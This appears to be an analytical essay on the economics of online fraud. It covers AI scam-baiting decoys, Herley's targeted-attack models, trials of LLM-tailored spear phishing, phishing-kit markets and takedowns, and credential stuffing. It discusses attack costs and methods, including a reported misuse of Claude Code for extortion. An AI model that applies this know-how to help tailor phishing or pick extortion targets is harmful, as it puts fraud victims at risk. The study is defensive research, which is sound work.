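If false positives hurt attackers, defenders can supply more of them. Herley proposed adding decoys, meaning plausible but worthless targets, to the population. Volunteers known as scam-baiters were already doing this by hand, mostly for fun. In the worked example, decoys that score exactly like viable people make the attack unprofitable once there are G/C of them for each viable person, which is 50 if an attempt costs $20 and 5,000 if it costs $0.20. Fewer decoys achieve little; with ten per viable person at $20 an attempt, 191 people lose money instead of 227. The number of decoys needed is inversely proportional to the cost of an attempt, so cheaper attempts weaken this defence unless decoys become cheaper too.

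Decoys have become cheaper. For *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022) built a mail server that replied automatically to known scam emails. About 15% of its replies got an answer, and conversations lasted up to 21 days. But in the month-long main experiment, 130 scammers sent only 150 messages, and a human fraudster was the main correspondent in just 42% of the conversations. In many of the others, the decoy was presumably writing to another program rather than taking up a fraudster's time. In a second experiment, 29% of the scammers who answered were writing to two of the decoy servers at once, so one scammer can deal with more than one decoy at a time.

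Language models make much better decoys. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that approached 2,638 scammers over five months, with a person checking each message before it went out. Nearly half of the scammers answered. Those conversations averaged 13.4 messages over more than ten days, and in about 32% of them the scammer revealed payment details such as a mule account (a bank account used to receive stolen money and pass it on). Defenders can report these accounts to banks, so a decoy can do damage even when the scammer's time is worth nothing.

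The concern about cheap, sophisticated cons raised in Complex Systems applies to decoys as well as scammers. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI scammers talking to AI decoys and real victims. The scammers' average profit turned negative when decoys made up between 55% and 60% of their contacts, or about 1.4 decoys for each real victim. That is far below the 50 decoys per victim in the worked example because the simulated conversations are expensive relative to what they earn. With decoys at 30%, a scammer lost about 32 points on the average decoy and earned about 53 on the average victim. The researchers chose the payoffs themselves, partly to match the earlier deployment, and warn against reading the threshold as a forecast.

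In a simulation by Satyam and colleagues, making each turn of conversation eight times cheaper for scammers raised their average profit per conversation from 29 to 40 points, and they never abandoned suspicious conversations. But because they stayed longer, they revealed payment accounts to 32% of the decoys instead of 22%, and used up their stock of 50 accounts in about 13 hours instead of 18. Real scammers can replace lost accounts, which the simulation doesn't allow, so the decoys' value as a defence depends largely on how much a new account costs.

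## Mass attacks, targeted attacks and automated tailoring

In the selection model, every viable person yields the same gain. In practice, attackers can take far more from some victims than from others, and this matters most to those who have to attack their targets one at a time.

### Two cost curves

Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted attacks by how the total cost C(N) grows with the number of targets N. In a scalable attack, C(2N) is far less than 2 × C(N), while in a targeted attack, C(N) is proportional to N. A standard example of a targeted attack is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes an email for one particular recipient.

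Mass and targeted attackers both earn N × Y × V, where N is the number of targets, the yield Y is the share who fall for the attack, and V is the average amount taken from each victim. Doubling the number of targets doubles income for both, but only the targeted attacker has to pay twice as much to reach them. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Herley told a workshop that with costs like a mass attacker's, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

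### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* begins by comparing how many people mass and targeted attackers can reach for the same money. Herley takes the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, which sent 350 million emails and made roughly $2,800 in sales, and assumes that it just broke even. An attacker who spends the same $2,800 on minimum-wage labor, at one hour per target, reaches 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

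To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker has to make up for this through a higher yield, more money per victim, or both:

yield ratio × value ratio ≥ reach ratio

A higher yield seldom makes up for a targeted attack's smaller reach. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and tailored ones fooled 72%. That 4.5-fold improvement does little to offset a reach ratio of 100,000 or more. Spam is a partial exception because its yield is so low. To match Storm's 28 sales, a targeted attacker would need to succeed with about 7% of the 386 people, which Herley concedes might be possible.

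But he expects competition to make it steadily harder. Mass attackers produce so many stolen passwords and hijacked computers that the price of both falls. They can respond by attacking more people at almost no extra cost. A targeted attacker who goes after the same things earns less per victim but still pays as much per target as before.

So the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average. Herley concludes that this is possible only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can tell from outside who they are. His example is wealth, where he says fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. That figure seems much too low for household wealth, but the argument would also work with 10% or 20%.

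In an invented town of 100,000 people, most inhabitants have $1,000 that a thief could take, and a few have far more. A hand-tailored attack costs $500 in labour per target and succeeds one time in ten. For the last column, we assume that software can tailor the same attack for $5 but succeeds half as often.

| People | Amount a thief could take from each | Average profit per attempt, by hand | Average profit per attempt, automated |
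|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 | $1,000 | −$400 | $45 |
| 1,900 | $8,000 | $300 | $395 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $9,500 | $4,995 |

An attacker working by hand can profit only from the richest 2,000 people, about 200 of whom lose money. The other 98,000 are safe from this attack however careless they are. Both of Herley's conditions matter here: wealth must be concentrated, and the attacker must be able to see who has it. The average inhabitant has $1,232, so an attacker who could not tell rich from poor would take in an average of $123 per attempt, for a net loss of $377. The result would be the same if the money were spread evenly.

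Czybik and colleagues report that in 2023 the email security company Barracuda put spear phishing at 0.1% of all phishing emails but linked it to 66% of data breaches.

Automation makes everyone in the town worth attacking. The number of victims rises from 200 to about 5,000, and 4,900 of them come from the group that attackers previously ignored. The hundred richest people still get the handmade attack, because its higher success rate is worth the extra labour above about $9,900 per victim.

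### Breadth and depth together

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models make something like the last column possible. Until now, in their account, an attacker could go for breadth, with one generic attack on millions of people, or for depth, with a lot of work on a single valuable target, but almost never both. They value an attack as

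value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit)

where an exploit is a working way of using a flaw in software. The last term is a set-up cost, and it explains why criminals concentrate on popular programs. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If finding a flaw costs even $1,000, the attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit.

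Carlini and colleagues therefore foresee attacks on software with few users as one of two directions. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 of them as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, excluding the time people spent checking. The researchers thought this was still too expensive for criminals, given how few people used each extension. When they reported the flaws to the developers, only one replied and fixed the problem. Attackers can profit for longer from a flaw that nobody repairs, which partly makes up for the small number of users.

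Attackers can also fit the demand to the victim. Ransomware locks everyone's files because nearly everyone wants them back, but many people have something on their computer that they would pay more to keep private. To estimate the cost of finding such material, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 apparent passwords, of which just under 70% were real. Cheap language models cost about $60 to $100, and a language model found over 600 apparent passwords, of which more than 95% were real. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents. However, people email passwords less often now than they did then.

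The language model did far better than the older tool when part of the collection was translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. It found nearly as many passwords as in English, while the older tool found only 21. People whose language used to protect them from this kind of search may therefore lose that protection.

Finding material for blackmail was much more expensive. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do it reliably. It correctly worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee. A search of a million pictures from the web, at about a cent each, found 12 with sensitive financial information, or more than $800 per find. Carlini and colleagues expected such costs to keep falling. GPT-4o mini was already over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at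 its launch, and better at spotting passwords. A similar drop would cut the blackmail search to cents per employee.

This would weaken Herley's condition that value must be visible. An attacker who can cheaply search every computer he breaks into doesn't need to know in advance which ones are worth the trouble. But he still has to break in, and the victim still has to pay. The search raises the income from a successful attempt but doesn't make the attempt cheaper.

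The best models of late 2026 can find and exploit flaws at an expert level, so their help is no longer limited to easy flaws in obscure programs. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that models were not yet as good as human experts at this work, and so would do little for the most skilled attackers, but that is now out of date.

In 2025, a hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services, according to an account by Anthropic reported in The Japan Times (2025). The model analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote a customised ransom note for each (The Hacker News, 2025). Seventeen victims is far fewer than a mass attack would reach, and the victims may not have paid what was demanded. But reading each victim's accounts is the kind of work that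 Herley assumed attackers could afford to do for only a few.

### Trials on people

Researchers have tested automated tailoring on people mainly through phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 101 people, mostly recruited through universities, who were each sent one email. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

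The automated emails cost about four cents each in computing, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes. Building the software took about 260 hours, which the researchers valued at $16,120. They estimated that AI would be more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 targets or more, and up to 50 times as profitable for large groups. The number of targets needed to recover the development cost depended heavily on the share of clicks that led to money: 2,859 targets at 7.9%, 10,213 at 2.35%, and 54,123 at 0.6%.

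Nobody lost money in the experiment, so these figures depend on assumptions about what happens after someone clicks. The researchers took the three percentages from ordinary online marketing and used an industry estimate of $136 for the income from each successful fraud. The fiftyfold difference is also due in large part to how little the human experts earned. In the most favourable case, the experts made about $6 an hour and the AI made $339. In every other case, the experts lost money.

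The click rates are uncertain too. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be from roughly 35% to 71%. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easy to look up. The human experts wrote a single email about research openings for students of any subject and sent it to their whole group, and it did as well as the emails that AI had tailored to each person. Because the recipients were so similar, tailoring to individuals may have added very little.

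*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment and gives the same four click rates, so it adds no independent support.

Researchers were slow to test tailoring in larger trials. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails sent to roughly 9,000 university employees, but didn't tailor them to individuals. The university trial by Czybik and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, made the same comparison and also tested tailoring. Click rates were about 10% for emails tailored by AI and 4% for generic ones.

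*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times, while the paper says the click rate almost tripled. Both figures probably overstate the effect of tailoring. The software could tailor emails only for employees with public information online, while 85% of the generic emails went to employees without any, who clicked less often. The researchers had also sent generic emails to 600 employees with public information. The click rates for these employees, counting only emails that arrived, were as follows.

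| Public information about the employee | Tailored by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% |

In this comparison, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8 overall. Each generic figure is based on only 10 or 12 clicks, so the true factor could be from about 1.25 to 2.5.

Tailoring barely helped with the people about whom the most was known. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, which made the emails vaguer. If this holds elsewhere, automated tailoring is weakest against the visible people whom Herley's targeted attacker would choose, and strongest against people with a modest online presence. Better models may well fix this, since those in the trial were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in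 a small side test.

The low rates may also understate the danger because the employees had received phishing training and been told that a test was coming. On the other hand, the messages did not have to pass a spam filter.

A click rate of 10% makes the economics of Heiding and colleagues much less attractive. With their other assumptions unchanged, an attacker would need about 90,000 targets instead of 10,213 to recover the development cost in the middle case. In the lowest case, each email would lose money. (Their model counts a minute of human labour even for a fully automated email, and without it the lowest case would still make a small profit per email.)

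In the same trial, a senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 employees, and 24% of those who received the emails clicked. The labour cost about $2.60 per click at the Russian average wage that Heiding and colleagues used and $17 at the American one, compared with about 30 cents for the AI. But if the attacker has only a limited number of targets, as in a single company, writing by hand is the better choice once a click is worth more than about $4 at the Russian wage or $28 at the American one. A click that might lead to a ransom could easily be worth that much, but one that might lead to a $136 fraud probably isn't.

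The total cost of AI-tailored emails still rises in proportion to the number sent, but at three cents each, $2,800 pays for about 93,000 emails instead of work on 386 people. At that price, the cost of tailoring protects few people from being targeted.

### Which details convince people

In *Engineered Persuasion*, published in September 2026, Francia, Hansen and colleagues looked more closely at what makes tailoring work. They surveyed 180 American workers, each of whom judged up to eight phishing emails written by GPT-4o. The participants knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details about their work themselves. When the emails used only the name of the workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding the person's name and job title raised this to 36.4%, adding their responsibilities left it at 36.3%, and adding a co-worker and a shared project raised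 it to 43.0%. Only the emails with all these details did clearly better than those with just the workplace name.

These are survey answers, so they can't be compared with click rates from real inboxes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has the same limitation, because it asked one group of 35 people to judge tailored AI emails and another 35 to judge real phishing emails. Francia and colleagues' participants did explain their answers, though. Many trusted emails that matched their daily tasks, while others became suspicious because a detail was wrong, such as a request for lesson plans sent to someone who never wrote any. An attacker who gathers details from the web will get more of them wrong than the researchers did, which may partly explain why the gain in the university trial was no larger.

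Tailoring may also make attacks harder to notice. Among people who said they wouldn't open the link, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while more said they would just delete it. An attack that sends different emails to thousands of people, and leads fewer of them to report it, is less likely to alert defenders than an ordinary mass attack.

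### When everyone gets tailored messages

No one has tested whether tailoring still works once everyone receives tailored messages. In both inbox trials, each person got one test email, at a time when most phishing was generic. The advantage could shrink as tailored emails become common, because part of it comes from their rarity. When a stranger had to spend half an hour finding out what someone was working on, an email that mentioned the project probably came from a colleague. The mention is much weaker evidence of that when automated research costs three cents.

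Suppose an employee gets 200 genuine emails a month that mention her current work, and one fake. She can reasonably trust them all. With 50 fakes a month, one in five of these emails is fake, and she would be wise to check before clicking. But even if she becomes much more careful, she may be worse off. If she clicks on 10% of fakes and gets one a month, she clicks on a fake once every ten months on average. With 50 a month, her click rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the same average.

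People seem to learn to recognise familiar tricks. At the university that Czybik and colleagues studied, phishing tests in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a similar generic email in their own trial got 4.1%, though the researchers note that holidays or unused accounts could also explain the drop. Emails that are all different are harder to learn to recognise. Employees can learn not to treat knowledge of their work as proof of identity, but they still have to open emails about their work. Tailored emails will therefore probably keep some advantage over generic ones, though a smaller one than in the trials.

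Attackers would have reason to keep tailoring emails even if it gained them only a few extra clicks. On the middle assumptions of Heiding and colleagues, a click is worth about $3.20, so spending three cents to tailor each email pays off if it adds one click per hundred emails. In the university trial, tailoring added between four and five. If that gain shrank by three-quarters, tailoring would still be worth the money, even if attackers as a group ended up no more successful than they are now.

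Tailoring should spread first to attacks like these, where each response is worth dollars. Advertising spam like Storm's earns far too little per email to cover the cost of tailoring, so it may stay generic for a long time.

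## Shared tools and easy entry: phishing kits

Heiding and colleagues valued the work of building their phishing software at $16,120. An attacker who had to do that work alone would need thousands of targets to earn it back, but most phishers avoid it by buying or renting a phishing kit. If 100 customers share a development cost of $16,120, each has to contribute only $161. A developer who spends D on a kit, has n customers and spends k on serving each of them breaks even at a fee of

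D/n + k

For the customer, this fee replaces most of the set-up cost in the profit condition.

The price of a phishing kit covers more than it used to. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that early criminal tools were hard to use, so a second market grew up to help buyers configure them. Developers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. These rental services may also host the fake pages and replace any that defenders block.

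### What customers pay and what they get

Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365* describes how the company's staff posed as customers and bought a phishing kit for about $400 in bitcoin from a seller who offered discounts and ran a help desk. The kit came with email texts, fake Microsoft login pages and a tool that accepted up to 9,000 email addresses a day. Microsoft traced at least $100,000 in payments, which it estimated to represent 100 to 200 subscriptions, and found that users of the kit had stolen the logins of more than 5,000 Microsoft customers. By these figures, the average subscription cost $500 to $1,000 and produced 25 to 50 logins, or about $20 per login. Both totals are minimums, so the true cost per login could be higher or lower. Subscribers sent hundreds of millions of emails in a year, which is at least 40,000 for each stolen login that Microsoft knew of.

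Some services are cheaper. *Microsoft’s Cross-Border Security Offensive Dismantles Global Cybercrime Networks* (Okeke, 2026) puts the entry price at $24 for RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers that criminals used to send phishing messages. Low prices aren't new. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) mentions a phisher who had bought all the necessary software for $60.

Lighthouse is a Chinese kit for phishing by text message. Customers pay a monthly fee, according to Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025), so each additional page costs them little. Google sued 25 unnamed people over the kit in November 2025. TechRadar's *Google sues Chinese hacker group which allegedly stole $1 billion* reports that it had produced 200,000 fake sites in 20 days, an average of 10,000 a day.

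Google's *A dual strategy* is less convincing on the harm. It reports over a million victims worldwide and between 12.7 million and 115 million stolen cards in the United States alone. Even the lower figure would mean about a dozen cards per victim, so the two numbers can hardly count the same people.

Krebs on Security (2025) lists the five groups that Google's complaint says divide the work: one writes the software, one supplies lists of targets, one sends the texts, one turns the stolen data into money, and one runs the support channels and recruits. The senders' banks of phones still need a live operator, because the one-time codes that victims type in expire within minutes.

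### The first nine hours

When a phishing page costs almost nothing, the attacker's income depends mainly on how long the page works. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this using logs from a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many fake pages load pictures or scripts from the real company's site, or send victims there afterwards, so the company's logs record the visits. The researchers matched logs from October 2018 to September 2019 with lists of known phishing addresses, which let them see about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company. For the timeline, they counted only customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud.

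| Average time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before detection | First victim arrives |
| Detection | 63% of victims have already visited |
| 2 hours after | In browsers with built-in warnings, the attack works less than half as well as before |
| 7 hours after | It works at most a tenth as well |
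| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim arrives |

The whole attack takes about 21 hours. Reports from the public come too late to help much, since the first one arrived on average 9.6 hours after the first email.

Suppose a phishing page costs $10 and brings in $1,000. Making the page free would add $10 to the attacker's profit. If victims arrive at a steady rate until the page is detected, detecting it one hour after the first victim instead of nearly nine hours after would prevent about 55% of the thefts and cost the attacker $550.

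Because pages are cheap, attackers can also replace a blocked one quickly. Of the emails that Oest and colleagues could match, only 4% linked straight to the final page. Most of the others went through a redirect, which an attacker can point at a new page without sending another email. When the researchers reported pages by hand, the attackers had often moved to a new address on the same server by the time browsers blocked the old one. Grouped by domain, campaigns lasted 13.6 days on average and the largest ran for 259 days, so a criminal operation can last much longer than the 21-hour life of a page.

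Defenders can still prevent fraud after a password is stolen. At least 7.4% of the company's customers who visited a fake page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. Oest and colleagues used the logs to flag tens of thousands of accounts for the company to secure.

### Free entry and vanishing profits

Low prices let almost anyone start phishing, and Herley and Florêncio argued that this makes it a bad business for phishers. They borrowed a model from the economics of fishing. Like fish in open water, the money that phishers can steal is limited, takes time to recover, and can't be fenced off. Each theft removes some money and makes the victim more careful with the rest. More phishing increases the total stolen up to a point, then reduces it because the pool no longer recovers fast enough.

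A single gang that controlled the whole pool would stop before that point. Independent phishers go on, since each keeps the proceeds of an extra hour's work while all of them share the damage to the pool. If H(E) is the total that phishers can keep taking year after year at effort E, and a is the cost of a unit of effort, including what the phisher could have earned elsewhere, newcomers stop arriving when

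H(E)/E = a

Total takings then equal total costs, and the average phisher would do just as well in another job.

In a made-up case, n full-time phishers take an average of $100,000 − $10n each per year.

| Yearly cost per phisher | Phishers | Total taken per year |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 1,000 | $90 million |
| $50,000 | 5,000 | $250 million |
| $30,000 | 7,000 | $210 million |
| $10,000 | 9,000 | $90 million |

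If each phisher's costs were $30,000, a single gang would employ 3,500 people and make a profit of $122.5 million. With free entry, twice as many people would phish and none would profit. If better tools then cut the cost to $10,000, even more people would phish, but their total revenue would fall by more than half. Herley and Florêncio therefore see rising phishing activity as a sign of failure. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said that phishing pays like other low-skill jobs.

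This holds only for the lower half of the table. Between the first row and the second, a fall in costs nearly triples the total. Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing cannot be in that part of the curve, because newcomers would keep arriving as long as extra effort raised the total. They allow that entry can stop earlier when the work is expensive, as in the first row, but think this doesn't apply to phishing, which was already cheap and had reached an estimated 66% of the population. It could well apply to kinds of fraud and intrusion that needed skilled people until recently. Cheaper attempts at these would increase total losses at first, and perhaps for a long time.

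It's also not obvious that phishers deplete the pool of potential victims. Herley and Florêncio estimated that 0.37% of American web users typed a password into a phishing page each year and that half of them lost money, typically $200. That gives $61 million a year, or around $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in one underground market. But only about one user in 540 would lose money each year, too few to shrink the pool much. Most of the depletion would have to come from a warier public and better filters.

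The $61 million estimate may also be too low. It uses the median loss from a survey whose mean was $886, and the mean would give about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because a few exaggerated answers can distort it. In another survey, one claimed loss of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. But if some of the large losses were real, an estimate based on the median leaves them out.

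### Who keeps the money

Herley and Florêncio argue that people keep phishing despite the poor pay because stories of easy money bring in newcomers to replace those who give up. Phishers who have learned how little it pays can make a better living by selling services to newcomers who haven't. Such sales to newcomers would help to explain why, in 2008, sellers asked about $80 to send a million spam emails that would have earned a spammer about $4.

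Selling phishing kits can pay well, but it doesn't always. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*, reports that YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man had made tens of millions of dollars for their operators. RaccoonO365's known takings were at least a hundred times smaller. There is no matching figure for customers' earnings in either case, and it remains unproven that sellers take most of the money.

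There is stronger evidence that a few attacks do far better than the rest. Oest and colleagues found that the top 10% of attacks drew 89% of the visits by known customers. If 100 attacks drew 1,000 visits, the ten largest would get about 89 each on average, and the other ninety little more than one each. The data measure visits rather than money stolen, and one criminal may run several attacks. Still, the typical phisher probably earns much less than the average, so phishing looks even worse for a beginner than it does in the fishing model.

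The model also treats all phishers as equally good. A phisher who is better than the newcomers can still make a profit after free entry has eliminated theirs. But sellers can charge for some of that advantage, since the large campaigns that Oest and colleagues examined used sophisticated kits that anyone could buy.

### Taking down the sellers

When many criminals depend on one seller, shutting that seller down should stop many attacks at once. Kratos, which police closed in July 2026, had 1,800 criminal users, who ran 15,000 campaigns a month, or about eight each (Antipov, *1800 преступников. 15 тысяч кампаний в месяц. 35 стран жертв*, 2026). Tycoon 2FA, a kit that gets past multi-factor authentication, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked in mid-2025 (Microsoft, *Defending the gates*, 2026). On March 4, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had seized 330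 Tycoon 2FA domains.

CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the takedown cut activity to 25% of its earlier level for two days, after which it recovered. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* suggests the takedown mattered even less, because detected attempts had already fallen from 11,199 in July 2025 to 885 in the month before the seizure, and they rose in the weeks after it. The 62% figure described the service at its peak, before this decline.

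Customers can also change suppliers. Criminals who targeted Japan were moving from CoGUI to Iron Man by mid-2026, months before Microsoft acted against both. A day after the Lighthouse suit, Google's general counsel said it already seemed to be interrupting the service, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Uses Courts, Congress to Counter Massive Smishing Campaign* (2025). Ford Merrill, a researcher who has followed these groups for years, told Krebs on Security that the operators would probably disappear for a while and perhaps return under another name. But he thought steady legal pressure, including on the Chinese companies that host the phishing pages, could raise phishers' costs.

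Some takedowns have done more lasting damage. RedVDS lost over 95% of its infrastructure, and Nigerian police arrested the suspected ringleader of RaccoonO365. Sellers have also become more careful. Tycoon's operator, for example, refused to deal with Microsoft's investigators unless a trusted intermediary vouched for them.

In Herley and Florêncio's model, this caution could backfire. Higher costs and restricted entry protect the pool, and in the table a rise in costs from $10,000 to $30,000 increases the total stolen from $90 million to $210 million. But this result assumes that a takedown changes only the phishers' costs. If it also removes phishing pages while victims are still arriving, each phisher steals less for the same effort, and the total can fall.

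### AI on the criminal forums

A beginner who can pay for a phishing kit doesn't need to write code, so AI has less of a skill barrier to remove, at least in phishing.

Hughes and two colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre looked for signs of AI adoption in more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They considered whether AI agents might do the work of a whole criminal gang, or whether coding assistants might make it easier to get started but leave the business much as it was. They found little sign of either so far. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. Skilled users mostly asked AI routine programming questions they would otherwise have looked up. AI had made more difference in trades that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, manipulated search results and some romance scams.

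Hughes and colleagues also doubt that "Dark AI", chatbots stripped of their safeguards, is replacing human teachers. People join these forums for company and status as well as instruction. When forum members did use AI, they mostly used mainstream products, and the safeguards on those products seemed to be having some effect.

Sceptics also have good reason to question the evidence. Security companies have a reason to present a small experiment as a major trend, and a successful laboratory attack doesn't show that criminals will find it worthwhile. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, which announced a suit against a Chinese kit network in June 2026, calls the network "AI-powered" but doesn't explain what the AI did.

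But the forum study came out in March 2026, before the models that can find and exploit flaws at an expert level. It excludes organised crime groups and states by design. It may also miss capable sellers, since Microsoft says many have retreated into closed channels.

Phishing kits can also have AI built in, so that unskilled criminals benefit from it without learning how to use it. *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that EvilTokens, which Microsoft disrupted in September 2026, used AI to help choose targets and decide whom to impersonate. It hit thousands of organisations in six months. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the number of accounts at 12,000, or about 2,000 a month. Tycoon, an older kit, has had an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, or at least 2,500 a month.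 The two counts may not measure the same thing, and a new service needs time to find customers, but on these numbers EvilTokens was no more productive than Tycoon.

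## Losses that spread between sites: credential stuffing

Even with a rented kit, a phisher has to deceive each victim. Credential stuffing skips that step by using passwords that someone else has stolen from another site. A breach at one site therefore removes most of the set-up cost of attacking all the others.

Lists of leaked usernames and passwords cost little or nothing. Thomas, Li and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion leaked usernames and passwords for *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017). They didn't have to buy any, because leaks that criminals first sell privately eventually turn up for free. The security company SpyCloud, in *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, puts the number of username and password pairs in circulation at 5.3 billion.

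The harm a leak does on other sites depends on how the breached site stored its passwords. Sites normally scramble them, but attackers can sometimes reverse the scrambling. Thomas, Li and colleagues had readable passwords for 86% of the 112 million LinkedIn accounts in their collection, but for none of the 69 million from Dropbox, which had scrambled them more thoroughly. LinkedIn's weaker protection put its users at risk on unrelated sites.

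### Profit per million attempts

What credential stuffing earns depends on the cost of an attempt, the value of an account and the success rate. The cost is the hardest of these to find. Langlois's article for Verizon, *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*, says only that trying each password on many sites probably costs very little. We assume $200 per million attempts. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google could check a million logins against a list of leaked passwords for about $190. Checking logins against a list is different from trying them on sites, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the scale.

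We assume an account is worth $10, the average price Verizon's researchers found for stolen logins and cookies on criminal markets, according to ASIS International. Malware had collected those logins, usually less than a day before they went on sale. An account broken into with an old leaked password may well be worth less.

The success rate of credential stuffing can't be much above 6.9%, the share of Google users in the leaks whose leaked password still matched their Google account. At most other sites it will be far lower, because most people on the list don't have an account there. If only one in a hundred does, the rate falls to 0.069%, even before the site blocks any attempts.

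| Share of attempts that succeed | Accounts opened | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 69,000 | $690,000 | $689,800 |
| 0.69% | 6,900 | $69,000 | $68,800 |
| 0.069% | 690 | $6,900 | $6,700 |
| 0.0069% | 69 | $690 | $490 |
| 0.00069% | 7 | $69 | −$131 |

The attacker breaks even at one success in 50,000 attempts. Above that rate, the success rate matters much more than the cost. At a success rate of 0.069%, a tenfold increase in the cost per attempt would lower the profit from $6,700 to $4,900, while a tenfold drop in the success rate would lower it to $490.

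The profits in the upper rows are unrealistically high. Selling 69,000 accounts would push the price down, and a free list attracts other attackers, who may have emptied the accounts already. Herley and Florêncio described the same problem of free entry in phishing.

Software already automates credential stuffing, so AI can hardly make the attempts cheaper. In data that Anthropic gave Verizon, credential abuse made up 22% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining initial access, but Enzoic, which sells checks for leaked passwords, points out that it isn't clear what the attackers were using AI for. AI could help attackers more after a login has worked. In the Enron experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a language model found about four apparent passwords per mailbox for well under a dollar, each of which could open another account.

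### Which stolen passwords lead to takeovers

Over the year to March 2017, Thomas, Li and colleagues compared stolen passwords from leaks, phishing kits and keyloggers, which record what people type on an infected computer. They checked whether each password still opened the victim's Google account. Where it did, they compared the odds of a takeover with those for a random Google account.

| Source of the password | Google users checked | Password still worked | Odds of takeover, compared with a random account |
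|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 751 million | 6.9% | 12 times |
| Phishing kits | 2.3 million | 24.8% | 463 times |
| Keyloggers | 1,616 | 11.9% | 39 times |

A correct password isn't always enough to get into a Google account, because Google may block a login from an unusual place or device, or ask for more proof. Most of the phishing kits (83%) also recorded the victim's location, and 16% recorded details of the device, which helps an attacker pass for the victim. The leaks exposed the location of only 3.8% of the people in them.

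Leaks may still have led to more takeovers in total than phishing kits did. They supplied about 90 times as many working passwords, with about a fortieth of the takeover risk per account, or roughly twice as many takeovers. But the leaked passwords had built up over years, and the researchers could check only 3.8 million phishing victims, although they had seen 12.4 million messages carrying phished data. If all of those were included, phishing could easily have led to more takeovers.

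### How common stuffing and reuse are

Langlois used logs from companies that provide single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many programs. Over two years, credential stuffing made up 19% of all login attempts on the median day. The figure was 12% for small organisations and 25% for large ones, and it reached 44% on the worst day. Attackers typically try each account only once, so their attempts are easy to miss among the logins of people who have mistyped a password. These figures don't measure how many attempts succeeded.

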